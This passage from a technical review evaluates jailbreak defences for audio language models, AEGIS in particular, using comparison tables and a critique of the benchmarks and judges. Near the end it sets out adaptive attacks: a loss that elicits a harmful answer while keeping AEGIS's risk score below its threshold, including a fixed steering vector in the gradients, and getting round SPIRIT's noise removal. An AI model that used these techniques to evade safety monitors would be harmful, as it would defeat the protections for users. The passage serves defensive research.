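The matrix A_ℓ compresses the activations into a much shorter vector, and B_ℓ expands it back to full length, producing a correction trained to encourage refusal. AEGIS multiplies this correction by the risk score g, so riskier requests get larger corrections. The factor α sets the overall strength, and AEGIS increases it step by step until the model meets a preset criterion for refusal. The developers train only the risk network and the adapters, leaving the original model unchanged.

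Liao and colleagues tested AEGIS on six models and three collections of jailbreaks. The average rate of unsafe responses fell from 17.9% to 0.4% when training included examples from the same collection, and to 2.6% when it did not. Protection against collections left out of training was uneven, and Voxtral-Small still gave unsafe responses to 10.3% of the jailbreaks in one and 13.2% in another.

The risk score reduces over-refusal. On Qwen2-Audio, always-on adapters increased refusals of harmless requests by 21.9 percentage points, compared with 5.3 when the risk score controlled them. For some models the increase was large relative to the starting rate, though Liao and colleagues call the average increase across models marginal. Voxtral-Small refused 3.2% of harmless requests without AEGIS and about 13% with the version trained on other collections.

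The team also compared AEGIS with other defences on Qwen2-Audio. The first three result columns show the rate of unsafe responses to jailbreaks from AJailBench, *JALMBench* and SACRED-Bench. The last column shows the change in the refusal rate for harmless requests, which was 36.8% without a defence. For each test, the team trained AEGIS without the collection being tested.

| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Change in over-refusal (points) |
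|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | – |
| RRS | 11.6% | 26.3% | 38.7% | +11.3 |
| OmniSteer (safety training) | 12.2% | 17.0% | 43.0% | +0.8 |
| ALMGuard | 13.1% | 22.7% | 43.6% | +12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.4% | 6.1% | 26.9% | +41.6 |
| Transcription with Whisper | 12.2% | 31.1% | 3.2% | +1.4 |
| Safety prompt | 9.7% | 27.0% | 33.9% | +12.0 |
| AEGIS | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | +5.3 |

AEGIS did best on all three collections and increased over-refusal less than most of the alternatives did. Transcription stopped most of the SACRED-Bench jailbreaks but nearly doubled the success of those from *JALMBench*, perhaps because a transcript made some requests easier for the model to follow.

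### Testing the comparison

The three collections contain about 3,800 recordings, apparently none with a perturbation computed from a model's gradients. In *Audio Jailbreak*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the basic set of AJailBench by having synthetic voices read out text jailbreaks. They put optimised audio edits in a separate set, which they found by searching over edit type and strength instead of following gradients. Liao and colleagues used 1,490 recordings from the "Origin" subset, which seems to be the basic set.

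They used 700 *JALMBench* recordings of harmful requests in different voices and 246 of a jailbreak that spells out a harmful word. The remaining 1,364 recordings, from SACRED-Bench, are conversations between several speakers. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Mitigation with SALMONN-Guard* (2025) introduced SACRED-Bench and a safety filter that reduced attack success to about 20%.

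The table therefore gives little information about the attacks that earlier made Qwen2-Audio comply with more than three-quarters of requests. It may also understate how well ALMGuard works, which stopped nearly all AdvWave attacks in its developers' tests. The comparison leaves out SPIRIT and adversarial training, the two defences in this section designed specifically for computed perturbations.

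Liao and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves and retrained several of them on AEGIS's data. RRS relies on pairs of harmful and harmless questions with nearly the same wording, so data without such pairs would put it at a disadvantage. The SARSteer team had also rerun RRS, with 100 samples instead of the original 1,400, and found no benefit. Neither rerun is good evidence of how well RRS works when trained as intended.

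The over-refusal figure for SARSteer also differs from the original results. *SARSteer* reports a balanced score, which combines the share H of harmful questions refused with the share S of harmless ones refused:

balanced score = (1 + H − S) / 2

For Qwen2-Audio the score was 0.7995, so H − S was about 0.60. Since H can't exceed 1, S was at most about 40%, compared with 21.6% without the defence. That increase of at most about 18 points is less than half the 41.6-point increase in the AEGIS comparison, but the two comparisons used different harmless questions and different data to compute the refusal direction.

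The choice of judge may affect the reported rate of unsafe responses as much as the defence does. Liao and colleagues found that undefended Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe responses to 12.6% of the AJailBench recordings, while *SARSteer* reports 48.8% on a sample from the same benchmark. *SARSteer*'s judge was prone to false alarms. In a check of 500 responses from several models, it flagged 43 that people considered safe and missed 3 that they considered unsafe.

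Like the probes discussed earlier, AEGIS's risk network could partly be detecting an unusual format instead of harm. The over-refusal test would probably miss this because it consists of short single requests. Harmless stories and conversations would test this better.

Independent results would help settle these doubts, but Feng and colleagues did not test any defence that changes a model's weights or activations. Luo and colleagues describe defences in general as limited and reactive compared with attacks.

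### Attackers who know about the defence

*SARSteer* includes tests labelled as adaptive attacks, but they are weak. Projected gradient descent succeeded on 24.4% of requests to undefended Qwen2-Audio and 6.0% with SARSteer. The same undefended model complied with 51.6% of the requests in unaltered speech and 27.2% with random noise. Because the attack did worse than leaving the recording alone, these results can't show that SARSteer resists strong perturbations.

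Two other attacks in the same tests began with text and used a synthetic voice to read out the result. One repeatedly reworded the request, and SARSteer cut its success rate on Kimi-Audio from 58% to 10%. The other added an optimised string of text, and its success rate fell from 14% to 6% with SARSteer. Each test used 50 requests. The rewording result is encouraging, but the paper doesn't describe an attacker who includes the steering vector in the gradient calculation, which would be simple to do because the vector is fixed.

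Djanibekov and colleagues argue that SPIRIT works against a highly capable attacker who can compute gradients through the model. But their attacker computed the perturbations on the undefended model. An attacker who knew about SPIRIT could search for a perturbation that survives noise removal. If the noise-removal program blocked gradients, the attacker could try the same workaround as for MP3 compression.

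Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attacks on AEGIS. An attacker with access to its weights could lower the risk score at the same time as making the harmful answer more likely, by minimising

−log p(y | x + δ) + λ × g(x + δ)

where y is the desired answer and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. If g stays below the threshold, the adapters never switch on and the attacker faces the original model. This might be difficult, because the model must still understand the harmful request in order to answer it. But the perturbation would only need to fool the small risk network, not hide the request's meaning from the whole model.
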